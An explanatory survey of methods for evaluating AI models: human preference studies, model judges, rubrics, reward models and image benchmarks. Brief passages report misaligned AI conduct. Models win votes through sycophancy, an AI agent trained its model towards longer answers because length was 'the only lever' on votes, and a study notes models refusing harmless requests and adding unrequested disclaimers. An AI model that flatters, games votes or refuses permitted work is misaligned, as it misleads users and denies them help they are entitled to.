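HUMAINE is a preference study run by Prolific, the recruitment company. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe a version with 28 models and 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. They recruited across groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants earned £9 an hour and chose their own topics. Every message went to two anonymous models at once, so both responded to the same user messages. Participants had to send at least three messages before voting, and the median conversation had six turns.

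They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four dimensions and overall:

- **Task performance and reasoning:** how well the model did the task and how sound its reasoning was.
- **Communication style:** its language, tone, personality and level of detail.
- **Interaction fluidity:** how smoothly it handled the conversation and adapted to the user.
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** its reliability, transparency and conduct.

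Petrova and colleagues derived the four dimensions from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 scales. They used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. In the main study, people called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Most conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking, which probably gave people little basis for comparing the models' ethics.

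Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers the study up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes that picked an overall winner. A single factor explains 65% of the variance in the study's five ratings. People seem to form an overall preference that influences their other ratings, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did when they marked off-topic answers down for factual errors. Asking for separate ratings may not prevent this. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that rating several qualities separately made model judges better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' assessments.

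The dimensions still contain some information. In about 42% of votes, the overall winner also won every dimension, or won all but one and tied on that one. In 41%, it won some and tied on the others. In the remaining 17%, people chose a model overall despite preferring the other on at least one dimension. These voters rated their likelihood of using the winner again at an average of 4.27 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.52 for the first group.

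### Why predictions stop at 66%

Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from the conversation, using length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that read both sides and named a winner improved this by about one percentage point. Showing it the rater's earlier reasoning didn't raise accuracy any further.

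In another attempt, Prolific showed a model which answers had won and asked it to explain why. Its reasons seemed sensible, such as the winner's commitment to a recommendation or use of named sources. Prolific then scored the answers for these qualities without revealing the winners, and adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. Developers who ask a model to explain their users' votes could easily mistake such explanations for findings.

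The limit may come partly from the voters' own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated comparisons chose the same side only 68% of the time. If HUMAINE's voters were equally inconsistent, the best possible accuracy would depend on how that inconsistency was spread across comparisons. If they had an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite in every comparison, they would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²), and a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If they were instead certain about 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, they would also repeat 68%, but a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time. The 66% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. Prolific plans to repeat comparisons with the same people to find out.

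It is probably a coincidence that 66% is so close to the 65% of variance explained by a single factor. Prolific suggests otherwise, but the two percentages measure different things. If each voter gave the same verdict on all five ratings, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but the votes would be no easier to predict.

### What demographics explain

According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but this figure is based on how much people wrote in optional comments, a loose measure of judging style. Demographic groups also differed very little in how often their votes were clean sweeps, partial wins or trade-offs. But a person who showed a pattern of ratings once was 2.7 times as likely as chance would predict to show it again, even with different models and topics.

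Petrova and colleagues had nevertheless named age as the main source of demographic disagreement. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

Both findings can be true. Suppose younger people choose a model 52% of the time and an equal number of older people choose it 48% of the time. Age then explains less than 0.2% of the variation in individual choices, so it is almost useless for predicting one person's vote. But the model's rating is about 28 points higher among younger people, which could move it several places on a leaderboard where ratings are close. Evaluators therefore still need a representative sample for the overall ranking.

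### Substance against flattery

To find out what wins votes, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on fourteen features, including sycophancy, engagement and how far each side achieved the user's goal, which Prolific uses as its measure of substance. In the earlier study, the scoring model was GPT-4.1. People cast the votes, but the feature scores are a model's judgements, and Prolific calls those for surface qualities proxies.

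Prolific compared wins by answers that were more effective but not longer or more flattering with wins by answers that were less effective but longer or more flattering. The first kind was 2.49 times as common (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60). If the model's scores are roughly right, this is good evidence that voters don't mostly reward padding and praise. But the ratio leaves out all votes that fit neither description, so it doesn't show what share of all votes substance decides. Prolific also reports that the gap between the two kinds of win narrowed from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to about six in 2026. It attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more votes for style to decide.

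The table gives odds ratios for an answer one standard deviation ahead on a feature. An odds ratio of 1 means no advantage.

| Feature | All votes pooled | Model strength held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The pooled figure for sycophancy corresponds to a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, and the adjusted figure to 53%. Pooling can exaggerate the effect because it attributes some wins to flattery that have other causes. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time because it is more accurate, and X also gives the more flattering answer in 80% of comparisons. Even if flattery has no effect on voters, the more flattering answer will win 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. Including each model's strength in the formula corrects for this, leaving the advantage that a more flattering answer has when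 the two models are equally strong. In HUMAINE, this advantage is about 40% of the pooled effect on the log-odds scale.

Prolific attributes the part of the association that the adjustment removed to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models would have the opposite effect. Their losses would make flattery look less successful in the pooled votes, so the odds ratio would rise after adjustment. It fell, so models with higher sycophancy scores must have won more often for other reasons. Perhaps the scoring model sometimes mistakes warmth for flattery, and stronger models are warmer. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 has a narrow confidence interval (1.10 to 1.15), but the interval doesn't account for this kind of scoring error.

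Older Arena votes also suggest that people like to be agreed with. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to score pairs of answers on 29 properties. Users who had expressed an opinion favoured support for it more than any other property. Users disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival had a 63% chance of winning if everything else was equal, but having fewer minor errors made no difference (49%). The models in that study are long out of date, but HUMAINE's recent votes show a similar preference for confidence. Answers that hedged appropriately were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91).

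### Why a small preference matters in training

An advantage of three percentage points hardly changes a leaderboard. When Prolific rebuilt its ranking without the effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99. A leaderboard also can't reveal a general drift towards flattery, because if every model flatters more, none gains on the others.

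Training is different because it rewards the same small advantage repeatedly. A reward model usually learns from pooled comparisons without information about which model wrote each answer, so it may learn the exaggerated effect. Suppose training makes a model's answers three standard deviations more flattering, and the effect on log-odds keeps growing at the same rate. The adjusted odds ratio implies that 58% of people would prefer the new answers to equally good ones without the added flattery. A reward model that learned the pooled odds ratio would predict 70%, so training would make the model more flattering than people's preferences justify.

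*From Lists to Emojis* reports that reward models can also develop a significant preference for particular formatting when less than 1% of their data is biased. One AI agent that Huang and colleagues studied drew a similar lesson directly from votes. It concluded that length was "the only lever" on them and trained its model to give longer answers.

Prolific finds no sign that models are becoming more sycophantic overall, because the correlation between a model's release order and its sycophancy score is about 0.01. Individual releases can still be too sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for that reason.

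### Conflicting evidence on length

In Huang and colleagues' first round, voters picked a winner between answers of unequal length 999 times, and they chose the longer one 72% of the time. In HUMAINE, the more verbose answer was slightly less likely to win. The French votes fall between these two results.

| | Huang and colleagues | Prolific | Zilinskas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of length | Token count | A model's score for verbosity | Token count |
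| Models | Ten trained by AI agents, plus NVIDIA's assistant, all from one base model | 51 from many developers | 116 from many developers |
| Conversations | Mostly a single question | Several turns | 89% a single question |
| Voters | Conference visitors and people online | Paid members of the public | Visitors to a public website |

Token count and the verbosity score may measure different things. A long answer in which every sentence is useful has a high token count, but a model may not score it as verbose. Prolific says that answers that are long because they are complete do win, and attributes those wins to completeness. Its verbosity score also seems coarse. Only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If every pair had contained a wordier answer, the less wordy one would have won about 85% of the time, which is far from an odds ratio of 0.94. Most pairs must therefore have received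 similar verbosity scores, even if their token counts differed.

The models also differed. One of the agent-trained models had a median answer of 61 tokens, and more than a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters. An opponent could often be both longer and better by answering the question fully. The longer answer won 81% of votes when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other, but only 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long. Similarly, in the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. If nearly all of HUMAINE's models write long answers, extra length may have done little to win votes there.

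The number of turns is a less likely explanation. In the French votes, the advantage of length was 10.9% after one question and 7.7% after several, a difference that could be due to chance. The voters could also matter, since people at a conference on language models may want more detail than the general public.

No study has tested these explanations against one another. Counting the tokens in HUMAINE's conversations would show whether the choice of measure is responsible, but Prolific withholds the conversations so that developers can't train on them.

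## Model judges and rubrics for open-ended answers

Expert judgement is slow. Graders for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, took over an hour on average for each comparison (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. They may also write a rubric so that the human or model grader answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one.

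### How a model judge reaches a verdict

To compare models A and B, an evaluator prompts a judge model with each request, the two answers without the models' names, and instructions about what makes an answer better. The judge can give its verdict immediately or reason first. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, used both methods. For immediate verdicts, they recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each option (A, B or a tie). When the judge reasoned first, they ran it 50 times per pair and counted the verdicts, because one run follows only one line of reasoning. Reasoning generally gave better verdicts, but it cost too much to use with the commercial models.

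Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Evaluators usually correct for this position bias by asking again with the answers swapped. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models A and B. It picks A's answer in both orders for 45 pairs and B's in both orders for 30. In another 20 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in the last 5 whichever comes second. A would win 65 times if its answer always came first and 50 times if it always came second. If the evaluator counts the 25 inconsistent pairs as ties, worth half a win each, A scores 57.5%. Randomising the order and asking once would give the same figure on average with half as many judge calls, but the evaluator would not learn that a quarter of the verdicts depended on the order.

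The evaluator then calculates a win rate or fits Bradley–Terry ratings. Random mistakes by the judge make those ratings closer together than they should be. If A should win 76% of comparisons, a 200-point lead, but the judge reverses one verdict in ten, A will win 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 24% = 71%, and the fitted lead will be about 154 points. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for these mistakes by including an estimate of the judge's quality.

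Finally, the evaluator checks the judge against people on a sample of pairs. A common standard is that the judge should agree with a person as often as two people agree with each other. If people each give the majority verdict 80% of the time, two of them will agree on only 68% of pairs, so a judge can meet this standard while giving the minority verdict on one pair in five.

### Self-preference

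A judge may favour answers from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written, and hiding the models' names doesn't change that. Even the human graders in GDPval could have guessed where some work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

Evaluators can detect self-preference by comparing model judges' choices with people's. If Claude's answers win 50% of the time with people, 51% with a GPT judge and 58% with a Claude judge, most of the Claude judge's extra 8 points are probably self-preference.

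The usual correction is to use judges from several companies. AA-Briefcase uses panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One panel member decides each verdict, and the same member grades a given rubric criterion for every model tested. If each judge overrates its own family by 9 points, the panel will overrate each of the three families by about 3. The three families benefit equally, but models from Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek get no such boost. Not every benchmark uses several judges, either. Artificial Analysis grades Code2Video-AA, a test of generated video, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon alone.

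### Length and other departures from human taste

Researchers have often found that model judges prefer long answers, which is why *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* adjusted for length. But people may like long answers too, and then a length penalty could make the judge less like them. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore measure a judge's preferences relative to people's:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

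Each x is a feature of the answers, such as the difference in their lengths, and each γ measures how far the judge departs from people on that feature. If γ for length is zero, the judge treats length as people do, though both may prefer longer answers. People's scores aren't directly observable, so the researchers calculated the judge's scores from its verdict probabilities and found the values of β and γ that best predicted the human votes.

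They tested six judges on 5,000 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Three features showed a clear difference for every judge.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | Range across six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

All six judges gave less credit for length than people did. If people like two answers equally but one is a standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1 will choose the longer one about 37% of the time, excluding ties. The judges also undervalued creativity, though nobody had told them to value it, so a better prompt might close some of that gap. The differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, but there were fewer of those.

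The finding on length is hard to reconcile with *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, where controlling for length brought a judge's ranking closer to Arena's. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same negative effect for GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They suspect the conflict comes from the difference in methods, since their study compared individual answers and AlpacaEval compared rankings of whole models. The prompts also differ. Until someone resolves this, evaluators should check a judge against their own users before they penalise length.

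The same formula can correct a model judge's verdicts. When it was fitted to between 20 and 320 human labels, the corrected verdicts matched people's judgments better than the raw ones did, and most of the improvement did not depend on the feature terms. A small set of human votes is therefore worth collecting even when a model does most of the judging.

A judge that matched people perfectly could still be a poor guide to safety or accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests. The preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and the judges gave more weight to style than to factuality and safety. This undermines the argument, common at the time, that a new training method had produced a better-aligned model because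 model judges preferred its answers.

Preferences can still track ability. Human votes on Compar:IA correlated at about 0.7 with several benchmarks, although the voters also rewarded formatting. The choice of models may explain the difference, since models that differ only in their post-training may vary more in style than in knowledge.

### Grading one answer against a rubric

The two replies about the discounted jacket show how a rubric works. The terse reply used algebra and got the right price, £100. The friendly one avoided algebra and got £96. An evaluator might grade them like this:

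| Criterion | Points available | Terse reply | Friendly reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full price as £100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains in words that the 20% came off the full price | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses fewer than 60 words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids algebra | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 12 | 7 (58%) | 4 (33%) |

Someone who disagrees with the result can now point to a particular line. They may think, for example, that the equation already explains where the 20% came from, or that a correct price deserves more than five points. The result also depends on the weights. If the price were worth two points, both replies would score 4 out of 9. An evaluator who finds that tie absurd could make the price a blocking check, so that a reply with the wrong price scores zero whatever else it gets right. FrontierCode has such checks.

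A third reply could meet all four criteria and still sound condescending. Adding "is not condescending" to the list would help only if graders agreed on what counts as condescending. Graders using a rubric also can't give credit for a good idea that its writers didn't anticipate.

Some criteria test less than their wording suggests. In AA-Briefcase, the rubric grader is given the submitted work but not the source files it cites. Artificial Analysis therefore tells the grader to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail one because it can't open the source. This avoids penalizing honest submissions for citations the grader can't verify, but an invented citation could pass if it looked right.

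### HealthBench and its graders

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations that a model must continue. A grader marks each reply against criteria specific to that conversation and, in some cases, against 34 broader "consensus" criteria. Artificial Analysis still uses the original grader, GPT-4.1, and adjusts the scores for length, which makes sense because a reply that mentions every possibility will meet more criteria.

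*MeditronFO* (2026), a project that builds medical language models, used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, and tested it on 29,511 judgements about whether a reply met a consensus criterion. Two to five physicians had labelled each case. The project measured agreement with macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that a reply meets and those it doesn't. A perfect score is 1. Gemma scored 0.698 against individual physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

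This is good evidence that Gemma can apply the consensus criteria about as consistently as a physician. But matching the agreement between people is a low standard, and the test didn't cover the criteria specific to each conversation. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on those and stricter on the consensus criteria. Subtracting a constant can't correct both differences, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has marked them. The same caution applies to HealthBench Professional, a separate set of 525 items that Artificial Analysis grades with GPT-5.4. A model that scores higher on one test than on the other may just have had a more lenient grader.

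### GDPval: professional work without a fixed key

GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. OpenAI recruited professionals with 14 years of experience on average to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. A typical task takes a professional seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task an average of five times.

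The main measure is a pairwise comparison in which experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They can weigh anything they consider important, including structure and appearance. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied most often, in 47.6% of comparisons on 220 tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. Because ties count as successes, two equally good workers would each score above 50% (55% if 10% of comparisons were ties).

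Presentation affected these results. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its calculations and the appearance of its files raised its win rate by five points.

OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The model may have more room to improve than this five-point gap suggests. Without ties, a grader that always gave the majority verdict could agree with individual experts up to 82% of the time, depending on how their disagreements are spread across tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

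Later users have replaced those experts with model judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a judge compares a model's work with a professional's and sees a rubric that the model doing the task does not. Three small judges agreed with each other on 72.3–77.2% of comparisons. Their verdicts are fairly consistent, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Maia Polo and colleagues found that different judges share many of the same biases. In Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, a panel of judges compares submissions in pairs. It sets ratings relative to one DeepSeek model, fixed at 1,600, so a rating alone doesn't show how a model compares with a professional.

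### Judging creative writing

Criteria for a poem are harder to write than criteria for a profit-and-loss statement. *Beyond Correctness* presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts for testing whether automatic judges share trained readers' preferences when neither text has obvious errors. Two writing instructors planned prompts in 51 genres, and 20 models wrote five responses to each. Eleven annotators trained for eight hours, then scored responses from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair qualified only if the two texts' scores differed by at least one point.

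| Type of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Range (one model, one language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General language models, with no extra training | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the best English result from a reasoning reward model. A model of the same size and series, but built on a different base model, scored 56.8%, so reasoning can't fully explain the higher score. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English despite reasoning at length.

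Most of these models weren't choosing at random, even though the first two averages are close to 50%. Random choices on the 1,200 English pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, but ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below chance, so it evidently tended to choose the texts that the annotators liked less.

*Beyond Correctness* also emphasises how much accuracy varies by genre, though much of this variation could be noise. For example, one reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which fits two correct choices out of eleven. The results on English scripts are more interesting, because 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50%. There seem to have been only about 23 pairs of scripts, but the models' shared errors suggest that they had similar preferences, which differed from the annotators'.

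Two other problems make these results less precise. Reward models from two different developers have identical English scores in seven of the eight genre groups, which is almost certainly a copying error. Correcting it would probably move the 52.7% average by a point or two at most. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied three times as much as the rejected ones.

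All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The pairs remain useful, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 of them in a newer test of judges.

### What accuracy on pairs can miss in a reward model

High accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful in training. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to a maths problem, 16 right and 16 wrong. A reward model gives one wrong answer the highest score but ranks the other 15 below every right answer. It ranks 240 of the 256 pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, an accuracy of 94%. But a developer who kept only the highest-scoring answer would keep a wrong one. Training that rewards high scores would also push the model writing the answers towards whatever features earned that answer its score.

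Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models and model judges, can expose failures of this kind. Frick, Li and colleagues describe it in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. It contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, every one known to be correct or incorrect, and 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers correlated the benchmark's 12 metrics with the performance of language models after training. This test is more relevant to developers than accuracy alone, because they need to know which reward model will produce the better chatbot.

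### Counting signs of slop

Evaluators can also avoid judges by counting features that readers dislike. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) measured the stiff, repetitive writing that people call AI slop. They gave 18 models 112 everyday tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, and collected up to ten attempts at each.

| Behaviour | Weight | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
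| Length inflation | 35% | Words beyond the task's upper limit |
| Repeated openers | 30% | Attempts at the same task that begin with the same five words |
| Flat rhythm | 20% | Paragraph lengths that vary less than in human writing from before ChatGPT |
| Stock constructions | 15% | A fixed list, including em dashes and "delve", compared with the same human writing |

The opener score is based on the share of attempts at each task that begin with the most common opening. If six of ten attempts begin with the same five words, the share is 60%. A model that never repeated itself would still have a share of 10%, so the share is rescaled to make 10% equal zero. A 60% share then scores (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 56 out of 100. Mistral Large scored 91.2 across all tasks.

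These counts are easy to check, but they don't always capture what a reader would call slop. In email, for example, the most common opener was usually a normal greeting to the named recipient. Removing greetings and headings barely changed the order of the models, and Mistral Large still scored 90.0. More seriously, a few very long replies can distort the length measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score, 19.2, although its typical reply was well within the limit. Much of that score came from three replies of more than 2,000 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. Capping the effect of each reply would have reduced the score to 8.3.

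Overall, Kimi K2.6 had the least measured slop (21.1) and Mistral Large the most (40.6). Because the researchers had chosen the weights for the overall score, they also tried 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large came last in 97% of them and Kimi came first in 58%, but none of the 500 sets reproduced the full ranking.

Attempts to validate the ranking failed. A commercial AI detector labelled all 18 texts it was given as 100% AI-generated, so it couldn't distinguish more slop from less. Every model scored higher than the human writing on a measure of vocabulary variety, so low variety couldn't serve as a sign of slop. Website visitors voted on which of two texts was sloppier, and higher ratings meant cleaner writing. A valid slop score should have a clearly negative correlation with these ratings, but the correlation was only −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.55 to 0.37).

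The votes were too imprecise to show that the counts were wrong. When the researchers simulated 18 equally sloppy models, chance alone produced most of the observed spread in ratings. The site used Elo with a fixed K of 32, so more votes would not have narrowed this random spread. Fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to about 4,500 balanced comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 16 points.

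Roongta and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the four scores separately, but their companion website combines them with the crowd rating, which gets 40% of the weight. The website's ranking has a correlation of only 0.21 with the paper's. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash is the sloppiest model on the website but tenth sloppiest in the paper.

### Measuring personality

Personality is harder to score because people disagree about what makes it good. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious whether a model should be more polite or more casual, and that arenas reward personality only implicitly, through votes for whole answers. A developer whose model wins more votes may not know whether people liked its warmth, its confidence or something else.

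Asking models to describe themselves is easy but unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about habits particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, but they did not match how the models behaved. A questionnaire can therefore give repeatable results without measuring a model's actual habits.

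Another option is to define behaviours that a judge can look for in a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, defines 809 metrics, each of which pairs an observable behaviour with a decision about whether it is good or bad for the user. A model judge scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The majority verdict of human experts matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667, which is higher agreement than in most studies of overall preference.

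The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviours (a spread of 38.6 points) than in showing desirable ones (15.9 points), so their ranking depends partly on how the two are weighted. Experts can confirm that a judge has identified a behaviour correctly, but someone still has to choose the weights. The conversations were simulated, so the results describe the models' behaviour but not its effect on real users.

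## Images and speech

Generated images and speech have some properties that software can check and others that depend on the judge. If a user asks for "three red apples to the left of a blue bowl", a program can count the apples and compare positions, but whether the light is beautiful is a matter of taste. Software can also check whether a synthetic voice says the words correctly, but only listeners can judge whether the voice is pleasant.

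### Checking whether an image follows its prompt

*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used automatic checks. It has 553 short prompts that specify particular objects, numbers, colours or positions. An object detector, a model trained to find and outline everyday things in photographs, looks for the requested objects, and a script counts them. A second model, CLIP, which matches images with text, identifies the colour of each outlined object. The script checks positions by comparing the coordinates of the boxes around the objects.

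The questions have right answers, but the models that check them can be wrong. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight models. The table shows four of these models.

| Image model | GenEval score | Score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
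| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks Gemini third of these four, while people rank it first. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, so it can miss a table that a newer model draws differently. Kamath and colleagues call this growing error benchmark drift. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-marked 227 images that GenEval had failed and passed 190 of them. That audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many bad images GenEval passes. The developers of the image model *i1* (2026) still publish a GenEval score, but "only for completeness".

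GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. This model answers one question about each element of the prompt, such as an object, a number or a colour. When people marked the images instead, the best image generator got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The benchmark has equal numbers of prompts at each length from three to ten elements. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be entirely right. Most of the difference between the two scores therefore arises because a single wrong element makes the whole prompt wrong.

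*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 much harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. When a vision-language model answered 117 difficult questions directly, it agreed with people on 68.4% of them. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die, and then used a script to count and add.

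They also tested GPT-6 Astra, which made its pictures by writing code. The appeal scores below come from an older model judge, GPT-4.1.

| Model | Prompts followed in full | Visual appeal (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (code) | 40.5% | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 5.51 |

GPT-6 Astra followed the most prompts but had the lowest appeal score, while GPT-Image-2.5 followed the fewest but had the highest. No person rated the pictures' appeal, so the appeal scores are weak evidence of what viewers would choose. The prompt scores are more reliable, but they measure reasoning as well as drawing, and image models evidently have trouble working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, that model's prompt score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, although it did no better on spatial tasks.

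Hu and colleagues leave out any image in which the marking model can't locate the evidence. This happens more often with images from weaker models, and some of the omitted images are probably failures, so the weaker models' scores may be too high.

### Votes and visual preference models

Developers mostly measure appeal through arena votes between pairs of images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that votes are too slow for testing every change during development. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes blind votes that its developers ran themselves because they had no access to the public arena's platform. The resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.986 with the public ones and put the models in the same order. Such close agreement is easier to get when models differ widely in quality.

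Developers use reward models for training, as they do for text. An early one, the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, takes only the image as input (*ReNO*, 2024), so a beautiful photograph of a dog could score well even if the user had asked for a cat. Later preference models, including ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3, also take the prompt as input. They learn from people's choices between pairs of images, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one image to the other.

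*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares training a reward model on comparisons between two images with training it on ratings of single images from 1 to 5. In the second method, the reward model gives each rating a probability, and the reward is the weighted average. If it gives 3 a probability of 20%, 4 a probability of 50% and 5 a probability of 30%, the reward is 4.1. Training with these rewards produced better-looking images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to ratings showing how good each image is, rather than only which of two is better. They may be right, but their evidence is a set of example images, and the annotators had different instructions. Those comparing pairs had to put prompt-following first, while those rating single images judged only visual quality and realism.

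### A developer's report with both kinds of result

The same report covers a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 before and after reinforcement learning. One reward model scored how well images followed the prompt and was trained to ignore beauty. A second scored aesthetics, and a third scored portraits.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: prompt-following | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Benchmark: aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |
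| Benchmark: technical quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Benchmark: real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Benchmark: creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |
| Benchmark: overall | 55.23 | 57.84 |
| Arena rating: images from text | 1115 | 1193 |
| Arena rating: image editing | 1256 | 1349 |

The new version's overall benchmark score rose enough to pass four competing models. Its arena rating rose by 78 points, which implies that people would prefer it to the old version about 61% of the time. Prompt-following and aesthetics, which had their own reward models, improved least on the benchmark.

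The benchmark is scored automatically, but the scores still depend on taste. The model judge was trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists, so it predicts how those artists would judge an image. The Qwen team also helped build the benchmark, so the arena votes are more independent evidence that the images got better.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

For nearly a decade, academic researchers have ranked image generators mainly by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID measures how far a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Researchers pass both sets, often 50,000 images each, through Inception-v3, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each image they keep 2,048 numbers, called features, from just before the network's final decision. They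 then compare the averages and the spread of these features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g record how much the features vary and how they vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_rσ_g

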